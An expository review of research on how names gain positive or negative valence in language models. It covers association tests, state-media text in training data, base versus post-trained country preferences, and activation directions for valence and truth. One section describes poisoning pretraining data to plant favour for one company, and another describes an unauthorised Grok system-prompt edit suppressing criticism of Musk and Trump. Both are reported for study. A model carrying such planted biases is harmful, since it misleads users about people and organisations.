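Psychologists disagree about why pairing a name with good or bad words changes how much people like its bearer. *Why Does Co-Occurrence Change Evaluation?* (Bar-Anan and Balas, 2018) explains the dispute in terms of two kinds of mental content, associations and propositions. An association links two ideas, such as "Bill" and "bad", without recording how they are related or whether the link is true. A proposition records both, as in "Bill appeared together with bad words" or "Bill is bad".

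On the associative view, a name can directly take on the feeling evoked by the words around it. On the propositional view, which De Houwer set out in *Propositional Models of Evaluative Conditioning* (2018), a person's liking for the name changes only after they form a belief about how the name and those words are related. For example, they may notice that the name keeps appearing with unpleasant words, recall that similar things tend to occur together, and conclude that the name stands for something unpleasant.

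Some theories include both processes. According to one, Simple First, a bare link always pulls a judgement slightly in its own direction, even when the person knows facts that point the other way.

One way to test these views is to see whether conditioning works on people who haven't noticed the pairings, since they can't draw conclusions from them. Most of the evidence here favours the propositional view:

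- Hofmann and colleagues found stronger effects in people who were aware of the pairings.
- *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* (2021) repeated, with 1,478 adults, a well-known experiment that had seemed to show conditioning without awareness. A small effect appeared under the original rule for excluding people who had noticed the pairings, but not under three other rules.
- Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017), in *Subliminal influence on preferences?*, found an effect in two experiments for items shown for a full second, but none for items shown very briefly. A brief glimpse may be too weak for any kind of learning, so this is less decisive than it looks.

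*Generalization Effects in Evaluative Conditioning* (Glaser and Kuchenbrandt, 2017) found that people's conditioned attitudes toward members of made-up groups carried over to members they had not seen before and to the group itself. If something similar happens in language models, a political party could pick up valence from its best-known politicians.

The two views can make opposite predictions about text. In "Merkel exposed the fraud", Merkel's name is close to an unpleasant word, so pure association should count against her. But a reader who forms a belief from the sentence should think better of her.

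### Turning neighbouring words into a score

Word2Vec and GloVe, two older language programs, learned by something close to pure association. They give each word one vector based on which other words appear near it in a large collection of text, so words with similar neighbours get similar vectors.

A simplified example with invented counts shows how a name can move toward unpleasant words. Suppose a program counts only how often each word appears near "court" and near "festival":

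- "fraud" appears 9 times near "court" and 0 times near "festival", which gives the vector (9, 0)
- "holiday" has the vector (0, 9)
- an invented surname, Tesk, has the vector (8, 1)

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Tesk's similarity is 72 / (√65 × 9) = 0.99 to "fraud" and 9 / (√65 × 9) = 0.12 to "holiday". The name can be this similar to "fraud" without ever appearing beside it, because it only has to appear near the same words. We can't tell from the counts whether Tesk was the defendant or the judge.

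In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used such similarities to build the word-embedding association test ("embedding" is another word for a vector of this kind). They modelled it on the implicit association test for people, which measures how much faster someone sorts one group with pleasant words than another. Their version compares two groups of names, X and Y, using a list of pleasant words, such as "rainbow" and "honest", and a list of unpleasant ones, such as "vomit" and "prison". Each name *w* gets an association score:

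s(w) = average similarity to the pleasant words − average similarity to the unpleasant words

The effect size compares the two groups:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

Here is a small example with invented similarities:

| Name | Group | Similarity to pleasant words | Similarity to unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | X | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
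| Brisk | X | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Corrow | Y | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Dunmar | Y | 0.18 | 0.26 | −0.08 |

Group X averages 0.09 and group Y averages −0.05. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.076, so d = 0.14 / 0.076 = 1.84. That is close to the maximum of 2, even though the similarities differ little. Adding 0.10 to every score would leave d unchanged, although all four names would be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. So the test can show that one group has a more positive valence than another, but not that either group's valence is negative.

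Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found that names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were. Researchers using the implicit association test had found the same pattern in people.

### Predicting people's attitudes from text

If names and other words pick up valence from text in roughly the way people's attitudes form, text statistics should predict those attitudes. Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, checked this prediction against 95 implicit association tests with about 200,000 complete responses. The tests compared pairs such as dogs and cats, gay people and straight people, and Denzel Washington and Tom Cruise. For the text statistics, they used Word2Vec vectors trained on a large collection of news articles.

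The 2017 method explained 13% of the variation in people's average results. Bhatia and Walasek then took 13,915 words that people had rated from unpleasant to pleasant, trained a simple statistical model to predict those ratings from the words' vectors, and applied it to the items in the 95 tests. This second method explained 26% of the variation, slightly more than people's own stated preferences did (24%). The text predictions and stated preferences together explained 41%, so the text carried information that people's direct answers did not.

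The method wrongly predicted that people would prefer Pepsi to Coke. Bhatia and Walasek suspect that "coke" picked up valence from the drug and the fuel of the same name. A private individual who shares a name with a notorious criminal could have the same problem, since Word2Vec gives each word or phrase only one vector. Current language models can use context to tell two people apart, but the context may not contain enough information.

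The correlation doesn't establish how the attitudes arose. People may absorb attitudes from what they read, or writers may express attitudes they already hold. Readers and writers may also be reacting to the same events. The text predictions worked best where participants reported strong cultural pressure to think a certain way, which fits any of these explanations. The study also predicted people's attitudes rather than a language model's output, and its vectors came from a program that cannot generate text.

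### Social groups in five language models

In newer language models, the activations for a word depend on the text around it, so a word no longer has one fixed vector. In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) used this property to measure the valence of social groups. They trained a classifier to separate 25 pleasant words from 25 unpleasant ones by their activations, which gave them a direction for valence. Then they wrote 4,096 phrases that each listed twelve traits, beginning with age and weight and ending with "male person" or "female person". They measured how far each trait moved the activations for "person" along the valence direction.

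The table gives effect sizes for half the pairs. A positive number means the first word made "person" more pleasant than the second did.

| Pair | ALBERT | GPT-Neo | RoBERTa | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender, transgender | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Heterosexual, homosexual | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Affluent, destitute | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.52 |
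| White, black | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.08 |
| Christian, Muslim | 0.27 | −0.15 | −0.63 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| Smart, stupid | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.48 |

All five models associated "transgender" and "homosexual" with less pleasantness than the alternatives. The results for religion were mixed, and in three models "Muslim" was the more pleasant word. GPT-Neo's result in the table reversed in a separate test with shorter phrases, where 65% of its most pleasant phrases contained "Christian" and 35% contained "Muslim".

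The last row is a useful check on the method because "stupid person" is plainly an insult. In ALBERT and T5, "stupid" made no measurable difference, so their other results deserve less weight. "Destitute" describes a miserable situation, so its score can reflect that misery without any hostility toward poor people, as probably happened with the Rohingya's valence scores. "Homosexual" may also score low partly because many writers who are friendly to gay people avoid the word, which would make the text around it more hostile on average.

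All five models are small and old by current standards, and the researchers tested general labels for groups, not named people or organisations. They also measured activations without checking whether the models wrote less favourably about the same groups.

### Do association scores predict a model's output?

Earlier studies often found that association scores were poor predictors of what models write. In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) propose a measure that they say does better. It uses the probabilities a model gives to possible next words instead of comparing vectors.

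The researchers start a sentence stating that two words are associated, put in the target as the first word, and record how strongly the model predicts each pleasant and unpleasant word as the second. They then rescale these predictions so that the probabilities of all the listed words add up to 1:

p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / Σ exp(z(u, t))

Here *t* is the target, *z* is the model's raw score for a word, and the sum covers every word *u* on the two lists. The target's valence is the average *p* of the pleasant words minus the average *p* of the unpleasant ones. The rescaling matters because some words are common after almost any text, so their raw probabilities are weak evidence about the target.

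Hodel and colleagues tested GPT-2 and two versions of Mistral-7B, a model from 2023. All three reproduced the ten human biases that the 2017 test covers, including those about white and Black Americans' names. The researchers then compared the valence scores with answers from the same models:

| Model and task | Measure | Agreement with the model's association scores | Agreement with human ratings |
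|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct rates single words for pleasantness | Correlation | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B labels film reviews positive or negative | F1 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2, with extra training on film reviews, labels them | F1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The scores predicted the answers much better than chance, which would give an F1 of about 0.5. But in both Mistral tests, human ratings predicted the answers better than the model's own association scores did. A model's rating of a word therefore seems to depend on more than the simple association this method measures.

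Hodel and colleagues showed that names have associations in these models, and that associations predict how the models rate ordinary words and film reviews. None of the rating tasks involved names, so they did not test whether a name's associations predict how a model rates or describes the people with that name. Rating a word from 1 to 5 is also far simpler than writing a biography.

### Where the analogy breaks down

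Some findings fit the idea that names pick up valence from neighbouring words. For example, associations with first names and surnames could explain why invented politicians with Western names scored higher than those with Russian names.

Other findings don't fit a simple transfer of good or bad feeling. Israel's name did not move the scores on all four tasks in the same direction, as it should have if it carried a single positive or negative valence. Models seem to have learned more specific links, for example between Israel and accusations of war crimes. Those links could still come from neighbouring words, but a single valence score can't describe them.

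Language models can also learn from what a sentence claims. "Tesk exposed the fraud" and "the fraud exposed Tesk" contain the same words, so a program that only counts neighbouring words treats them alike. A language model also uses word order, so its predictions about Tesk can differ between the two sentences. It can also take into account a negation or an unreliable source. In the German election test, models mostly followed the clear passages, but those passages were in the prompt. Models may use such information less well when they learn it from training text.

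The case of Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. In early 2023, he published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. In 2024, he wrote that chatbots from several companies had become hostile toward him, including one that said it hated him. He suspected that they had learned this from coverage of the Bing story.

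That is plausible, but besides putting his name near unpleasant words, articles criticised him outright or blamed him for the limits that Microsoft then placed on its chatbot. Some chatbots may have found such articles through a web search while answering, in which case training had little effect on their replies. A few striking replies about one person, with no comparison to similar journalists, can't show which explanation is right, or even that models treated him unusually badly.

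### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Training on state media, which the next section covers, changes the neighbouring words, the claims and the sources all at once. A better test would be to train a model on text about invented people and vary only how each name relates to the unpleasant words. The sentences below would separate these three factors.

| Training sentence | Effect on Tesk's valence if only neighbouring words matter | Effect if the model uses the claim |
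|---|---|---|
| Tesk walked past the court during the fraud trial. | Lower | Little change |
| Tesk committed the fraud. | Lower | Lower |
| Tesk did not commit the fraud. | Lower | Little change |
| Tesk exposed the fraud. | Lower | Higher |
| A website known for hoaxes reported that Tesk committed the fraud. | Lower | Little change |

Each type of sentence would need many names and wordings, with every name appearing equally often. Researchers would have to rotate the names between the types, as Staats and Staats did with Tom and Bill, so that a pleasant-sounding name couldn't produce the result. They would also have to check each name's valence before training.

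The choice of test afterwards matters just as much. If researchers asked the model to describe Tesk, it might repeat that Tesk committed fraud, which would only show that it remembered a fact. Page's experiment had a similar problem, because the students' ratings could reflect their understanding of the experiment without any change in what they liked. A name-substitution test would avoid this by putting Tesk's name into new sentences that are unrelated to fraud and already determine the answer.

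The result might well be mixed. If a model rated the Tesk who exposed the fraud favourably, but less favourably than a Tesk who had exposed something with a milder name, it would be using what the sentence claims, but the words near the name would still be lowering its rating. Simple First predicts that pattern in people.

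## At which stage of training does the valence arise, and can it be planted?

Two studies from May 2026 disagree about when a model acquires its valence toward a country. One traces favourable answers about governments to pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. The other finds almost no preference between countries in most base models and a strong one in some models after post-training. Developers who want to change a valence need to know which is right, because changing the pretraining text may mean retraining the model from scratch.

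### Government-scripted news in the training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that governments that control their press already influence language models, so far mostly without intending to. Five of its six studies are about China.

About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, share long stretches of wording with state-written articles. These documents make up 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese documents and are about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese Wikipedia. The state-written articles used for comparison were 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought. Among CulturaX documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share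 that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised phrases typical of the state articles. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus, the first ten words of 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, and did at least as well as they did with phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web. The articles were therefore probably in the models' training data, but this doesn't show that they changed the models' answers.

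The third study is the only one in which researchers changed a model's training data, so the causal claim depends on it. They took Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which had been trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, matched for topic and date, and another on ordinary Chinese web pages. Every version then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training.

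After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave more favourable answers than the original model to almost 80% of the questions in Chinese, where 50% would mean no change. Training on unscripted news or web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy. The training also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many characters with the training text.

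The matched news articles make this good evidence that the scripts themselves matter, not only their topics. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the articles last, and text from late in training tends to influence a model more. Its training data also included little other Chinese text to balance them. Every question was about China, so the study can't distinguish a more favourable valence for the name from newly learned claims. A model that has learned to call China a democracy might still rate China and Sweden the same in an unrelated sentence about a broken promise.

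The remaining three studies compare answers in different languages:

- **Researchers' own questions:** Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, after translation had hidden the original language. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With a model as judge, the figure for China was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.
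- **Real users' questions:** The researchers found the same difference with questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party that people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.
- **Other countries:** They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where press freedom was low, four OpenAI and Anthropic models tended to describe the country's government more favourably in its own language than in English. Where press freedom was high, there was little difference, or the local language was slightly less favourable.

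The researchers chose the language of each question, so these studies show that language changes the answers, but the link to state control of the media is a correlation. People writing in Chinese might describe China more favourably than people writing in English even without government scripts, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues did rule out the possibility that models are simply more agreeable in the languages of less free countries, because the pattern didn't appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages.

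The language comparisons also can't show which stage of training produces the valence, because all the commercial models had been through post-training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts when both answered in Chinese. Language can't explain that gap, which suggests that developers' choices matter too.

### Seven models before and after post-training

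*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compares seven base models with their post-trained versions, one pair each from Mistral (France), Meta and Google (United States), and Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI (China). All the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The researchers wrote 79 short conflict scenarios with blanks for two countries, and filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries. In one scenario, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace and is shot down. The first country blames a navigation error, and the second calls the intrusion deliberate. Each pair appeared in both orders, and each type of conflict had versions that named the aggressor first and others that named the defender first.

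For every scenario, each model answered one question about which country acted more justifiably and another about which acted less justifiably. If the countries are China and Japan, a model that favours China should choose China for the first question and Japan for the second. A model that chooses China both times may be reacting to the wording or to the order of the options. Bladon and Bent therefore applied a consistency filter, which kept only the 31 scenarios in which the chosen country changed between the two questions in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. A cutoff of 50% kept 75 scenarios and didn't change the direction of the results.

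The score for China is a difference in log-odds:

score = log P(China) − log P(other country)

Zero means no preference. A score of +1 means the model gives China about 2.7 times the probability of the other country, and +3 means about 20 times. The table shows the average scores of the four Chinese model families in English.

| Model family | Developer | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
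| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from almost no preference to favouring China by about 18 to 1. GLM and Baichuan also moved toward China, but both ended close to neutral. Yi moved slightly away. The three Western families moved away from China by 0.72 to 2.04.

Bladon and Bent conclude that six of the seven families moved toward the developer's side. This fits the Western models only loosely, because they moved away from China but not necessarily toward their own countries. Mistral's post-trained model, for instance, disfavoured France when prompted in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when prompted in French (+0.45).

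Seven families are also too few to establish a general rule. If each had moved in a random direction, a split of six to one or seven to none would still happen one time in eight (p = 0.125). A second test that also uses the size of each model's movement gives p = 0.032, but more than a third of the total movement came from Qwen. GLM is a doubtful case. Its base model behaved unlike the other six, possibly because its developer had already included some assistant-style training, and Bladon and Bent leave it out of their claim that base models are close to neutral.

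The test may also miss preferences that base models have. It uses the probabilities a model gives to the letters A and B, and Mistral's base model gave the two letters a combined probability of only 0.0004, so its score reflects a tiny part of what it predicted. The other base models put nearly all their probability on the two letters, but a model that hasn't learned to answer questions may choose a letter without using what it has learned about the countries. Bladon and Bent acknowledge they can't rule this out.

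Even Qwen's result depends on how the model answers. When the researchers let it explain its reasoning in a sentence or two first, it picked China about as often as the other country, and its log-odds when it chose fell to +0.84. Telling it to answer as neutrally as possible also reduced the preference, from +3.09 to +1.37 on the question about who acted more justifiably. Alibaba's post-training clearly had an effect, but +2.91 poorly predicts what a user would read in a longer answer.

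The models show the preference even for invented countries. Among eight of these, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, while Mistral rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral. The sound of a name seems to be enough to produce the preference, as it was for the obscure politicians who shared the first name Piotr.

### Evidence that base models already have the associations

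By contrast, in the large name-substitution test by Elbouanani and colleagues, base models already showed the same pattern across politicians, countries and companies as post-trained models, and the average size of the bias fell from 0.432 to 0.346 with post-training.

The similar pattern is better evidence than the fall in the average score. The fall's effect size is only 0.086, and the paper also gives the same two averages for a comparison of how much results vary between languages, so one pair may be a mistake. Elsewhere, it describes the base models as having the weaker bias. Because the scores are standardised, the average could also fall without names changing fewer labels.

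*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of several models from the whole course of training. The test compares the probability of a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people, with that of the same sentence using "diligent". It suits base models because it doesn't ask for an answer. In a 1-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2, the preference for stereotyped sentences grew mostly during the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly stable through the rest of pretraining and post-training.

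The preferences also tended to be stronger where the group and the stereotyped word appeared together more often in the training text. This correlation was absent before training and appeared within the first few thousand steps. It fits the idea that names pick up valence from neighbouring words, but it doesn't show that appearing together caused the preferences. The researchers measured stereotypes about groups such as nationalities and religions, not attitudes to individuals.

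*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified samples of the text used to train three open model families. For every right-leaning document, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning ones in the pretraining data and between 4.5 and 6.3 in the post-training data. Political documents made up about 2.5% of the post-training data, compared with 5.4% of the pretraining data.

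They then compared each dataset's positions on eight issues, such as migration and welfare, with those of the model trained on it, and found an average correlation of 0.88. OLMo 3 was the only family with data available from every stage. Its base model already leaned in the same directions as the later versions, though more weakly.

The study shows that models' positions resemble their training text, but it doesn't identify which text produced them. The pretraining datasets are so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model's positions would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The study also covers policies rather than named people or groups, and a model could learn to favour higher welfare spending without favouring the politicians who propose it.

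### Explaining the disagreement

The two studies from May 2026 contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Waight and colleagues showed that pretraining text can change a model's answers about a government, but they didn't compare models before and after post-training. Bladon and Bent did, without changing any training text. Post-training also uses data, so the two causes in "the humans, not the data" overlap.

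The conflict with Elbouanani and colleagues is sharper because both teams compared base and post-trained models, and used some of the same model families. The difference between their tasks may explain part of the conflict. In the name-substitution test, the sentence is supposed to determine the label, and post-training may teach a model to follow the text more closely. In the conflict scenarios, the text leaves the answer open and the model has to take a side. Post-training could therefore make names matter less in the first task and more in the second.

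Model size is a weaker explanation. Elbouanani and colleagues found stronger biases in larger models, so small base models might have associations too weak for Bladon and Bent's test to detect. But Yahia and colleagues found stereotypes in models with only 1 billion parameters.

A more promising explanation is that a model can hold an association without expressing it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Donald Trump's presidency was" by calling it a disaster for the environment, while the post-trained model gave the dates of his first term and began a list of its key aspects. The base model also completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and one about the American Civil Liberties Union, whose causes are mostly liberal, as if each organization had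 written its own. The post-trained model described both organizations as an outsider would.

A base model may have no single attitude to a name, because it continues a text in the voice of whoever seems to be writing, and that writer could be an admirer or a critic. Strong positive and negative associations could cancel out when averaged over many neutral conflict scenarios, making the model look neutral. Post-training gives the model a more consistent voice, which could then favour one side.

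Tam also compared the models' activations along a direction that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. Tam had found this direction in earlier work on the post-trained model. Across the 84 sentences, the base model's values along it ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the post-trained model's from −0.01 to 0.39. Tam then steered both models with narrower directions for particular kinds of partisan language. When Tam used the direction for attacks on Joe Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes a joke, but the post-trained model still described them neutrally.

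Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place and cuts its connection to the text. "Cuts" is probably too strong. In Tam's earlier experiments, steering the post-trained model along the whole partisan direction reversed some of its positions, so some connection must remain. Because Tam found the direction in the post-trained model, the base model's values along it may not measure partisanship. Tam also studied only one small model, and other developers' post-training may work differently.

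Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) draw another distinction in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*. They asked OLMo 3 for thousands of arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, then put each question into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They counted a preference as deep if the same answer kept returning and shallow if it depended on the original wording.

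| Stage of OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) | Questions with a deep preference | Questions with a shallow preference |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After training on example answers | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most deep preferences existed before post-training, which added many shallow ones. A choice of butterfly is only an analogy for an attitude to a person or country, but if names work the same way, tests that ask a question in one fixed format will tend to find preferences from post-training, and tests that vary the context will tend to find older ones. Qwen's preference for China fits this pattern only partly, because it survived three rewordings of the question, as a deep preference would, but almost disappeared from the model's choices when the model explained itself first.

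Post-training can also create a preference that the base model didn't show. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3.1 through each stage. The base model had no preference for harmless options, but one appeared when the developers trained it on pairs of answers with one marked as better. A related model went through the same stages without acquiring the preference, but its pairs were ranked by the quality of reasoning, not the behaviour of an assistant. The effect of post-training therefore seems to depend on what the ratings reward, which could be why it changed Qwen so much and Yi so little. Bladon and Bent can't say whether any developer intended the change, and they couldn't check whether the ratings explain the difference because the companies don't publish enough about their post-training.

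These results suggest that pretraining supplies most of a name's associations and that post-training affects which of them appear in answers, sometimes adding new preferences. Bladon and Bent's own figures give this some support. All seven base models became more favourable to China, by between 0.06 and 0.81, when the prompts were in Chinese, as expected if they had already learned more favourable associations from Chinese text. The evidence is weak, because most of the shifts are small and the researchers had Claude translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which could have affected the answers. A better test would compare the probabilities that base models assign to sentences differing only in the country's name, as Yahia and colleagues did with stereotypes.

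### Planting an attitude to one name

The Llama 2 experiment shows that someone who controls part of the training text can make a model more favourable to a government. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can be made to favour a company in the same way. They trained small models from scratch on data that included a small amount of text favouring one company over a rival (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna).

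They then gave the models new statements favouring the promoted company, and the same statements with the two names swapped, and recorded which version each model gave a higher probability. An ordinary base model with 1.3 billion parameters gave a higher probability to the version favouring the promoted company 52.5% of the time. With the planted text, the figure was 71.5%. The table shows this increase, in percentage points, for three model sizes.

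| Parameters | Increase in the base model | Increase after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Planting an attitude worked about equally well at every model size. Ordinary post-training, which contained none of the planted text, then removed much of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. That is reassuring, but the trend may not continue in commercial models, which are far larger than any of these. Post-training may also have only hidden the attitude rather than erased it, as Tam argues for partisanship. In that case, further training or an unusual prompt might bring it back.

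In the Llama 2 experiment, by contrast, the effect was still strong after post-training. Several differences could explain this. The state media came at the end of pretraining, when new text has more influence, while Graf and colleagues mixed the planted text in throughout pretraining. The Llama 2 experiment also used Chinese for the added text and the main test but English for post-training, so post-training may have changed the model's Chinese answers less. The measures also differed, with one team comparing written answers and the other comparing probabilities.

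A developer can plant valence more directly through post-training, which worked for the deliberately left-leaning and right-leaning models in Rozado's comparison. Anyone else would mainly have to plant it through the pretraining text, which they can influence because much of it comes from public websites.

### Grok's answers about Musk and Trump

A developer can also change how a model treats a name without any training, by editing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without approval and that the company had reversed it.

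That instruction removed one kind of evidence from Grok's answers without telling it to praise either man, so each remaining statement could be true while the overall picture was too favourable. It was also much easier to correct than a valence from training, because deleting a line was enough. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up South Africa's racial politics, and xAI blamed another unauthorised change. Waight and colleagues mention that episode as an example of direct control by a developer, in contrast to the indirect influence of state media.

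A third episode is harder to explain. In November 2025, Grok praised Musk extravagantly to users, even claiming that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said people had manipulated it with adversarial prompts, which are designed to produce bad answers. Leading questions could produce such replies, but so could training or a line in the system prompt, and we can't tell from the replies alone which was responsible. Asking the same questions about other executives would show whether the praise was specific to Musk. Finding its source would also require the system prompt in use at the time and versions of the model from before and after post-training.

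## How is valence represented inside a model, and does it affect what the model accepts as true?

A model's replies can show that it treats two names differently, but they reveal little about how the name changes the reply. To study that, researchers examine the model's activations. They have found directions that represent valence in many models, and one team reports that a single direction represents both how good something is and whether the model accepts a statement as true. If names also move the activations along that direction, a politician's reputation could affect which claims about them a model accepts, even claims unrelated to that reputation. Researchers have evidence for parts of this explanation, but apparently nobody has tested it as a whole.

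### How researchers find a valence direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, set out the approach that much later work builds on. They generated short film reviews from a template, with either positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or negative ones ("horrible", "hated"), and recorded the model's activations at the adjective. The simplest of their five methods for finding a sentiment direction was to subtract the average activation for the negative words from the average for the positive ones.

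In the first layer of GPT-2, all five methods gave similar directions, with cosines between 0.73 and 0.99. The cosine between a random direction and any of them was at most about 0.02. Directions fitted to only 60 adjectives gave sensible readings in ordinary text, including the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. The readings also depended on context. In "You never fail", the reading at "fail" started negative and became positive in later layers.

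The researchers used activation patching to test whether the model uses the direction. They ran the model on a positive review and a negative one of the same length, copied the value along the direction from one run into the other, and checked whether the prediction changed. On real film reviews, patching along a direction fitted specifically to change predictions reversed 53.5% of the predictions of Pythia, a small open model, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. Directions found by the four simpler methods reversed only 12–17%.

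*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) later found a similar gap between detecting a property and changing it. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best steered it. A model may therefore have different valence directions for different purposes rather than a single "valence direction".

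Tigges and colleagues also found that a model can temporarily store sentiment at a name. They gave Pythia stories in which John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both get an invitation. To predict how John feels, the model gathered information at the comma after "John hates parties" and then at John's name when it reappeared. Changing the activations at the commas alone weakened the correct prediction by 37%, about as much as changing those at the words before them (38%). But this sentiment is John's feeling about parties, not a judgement of John, and it comes from the story, not from training.

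### One axis for "good" and "true"

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the strongest claim about valence and truth. They mainly tested the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B on 175 value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model answered A for support or B for oppose, and in a second version of the task it rated its support from 0 to 9.

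For each layer, the researchers calculated the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. They used 134 statements that the model supported and opposed about equally often, so that the topic would not dominate. The directions from the two answer formats were most alike at layer 28 of 48, with a correlation of 0.76. At that layer, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variation in activations and correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers. No other component's correlation with the answers reached 0.3.

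The researchers then steered the model along this axis while it did other tasks:

- **News headlines:** Steering changed whether the model called a headline positive or negative, although the answers used different letters (M and N) from the value statements.
- **Word pairs:** The model chose between two words without any meaningful context. Steering moved its choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", with an effect of 0.80 on the researchers' scale. For neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana", the effect was 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

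To test for truth, they asked the models whether statements like "'a' comes before 'b'" were right or wrong and calculated the main direction for that task. They did the same for judgements of whether single words were positive or negative. The table compares each of these directions with the original axis in all eight models. "Readings" is the correlation between the same items' positions along the two directions being compared, and "directions" is the correlation between the directions themselves.

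| Model | Word valence: readings | Word valence: directions | Truth: readings | Truth: directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
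| Mistral 7B | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 |

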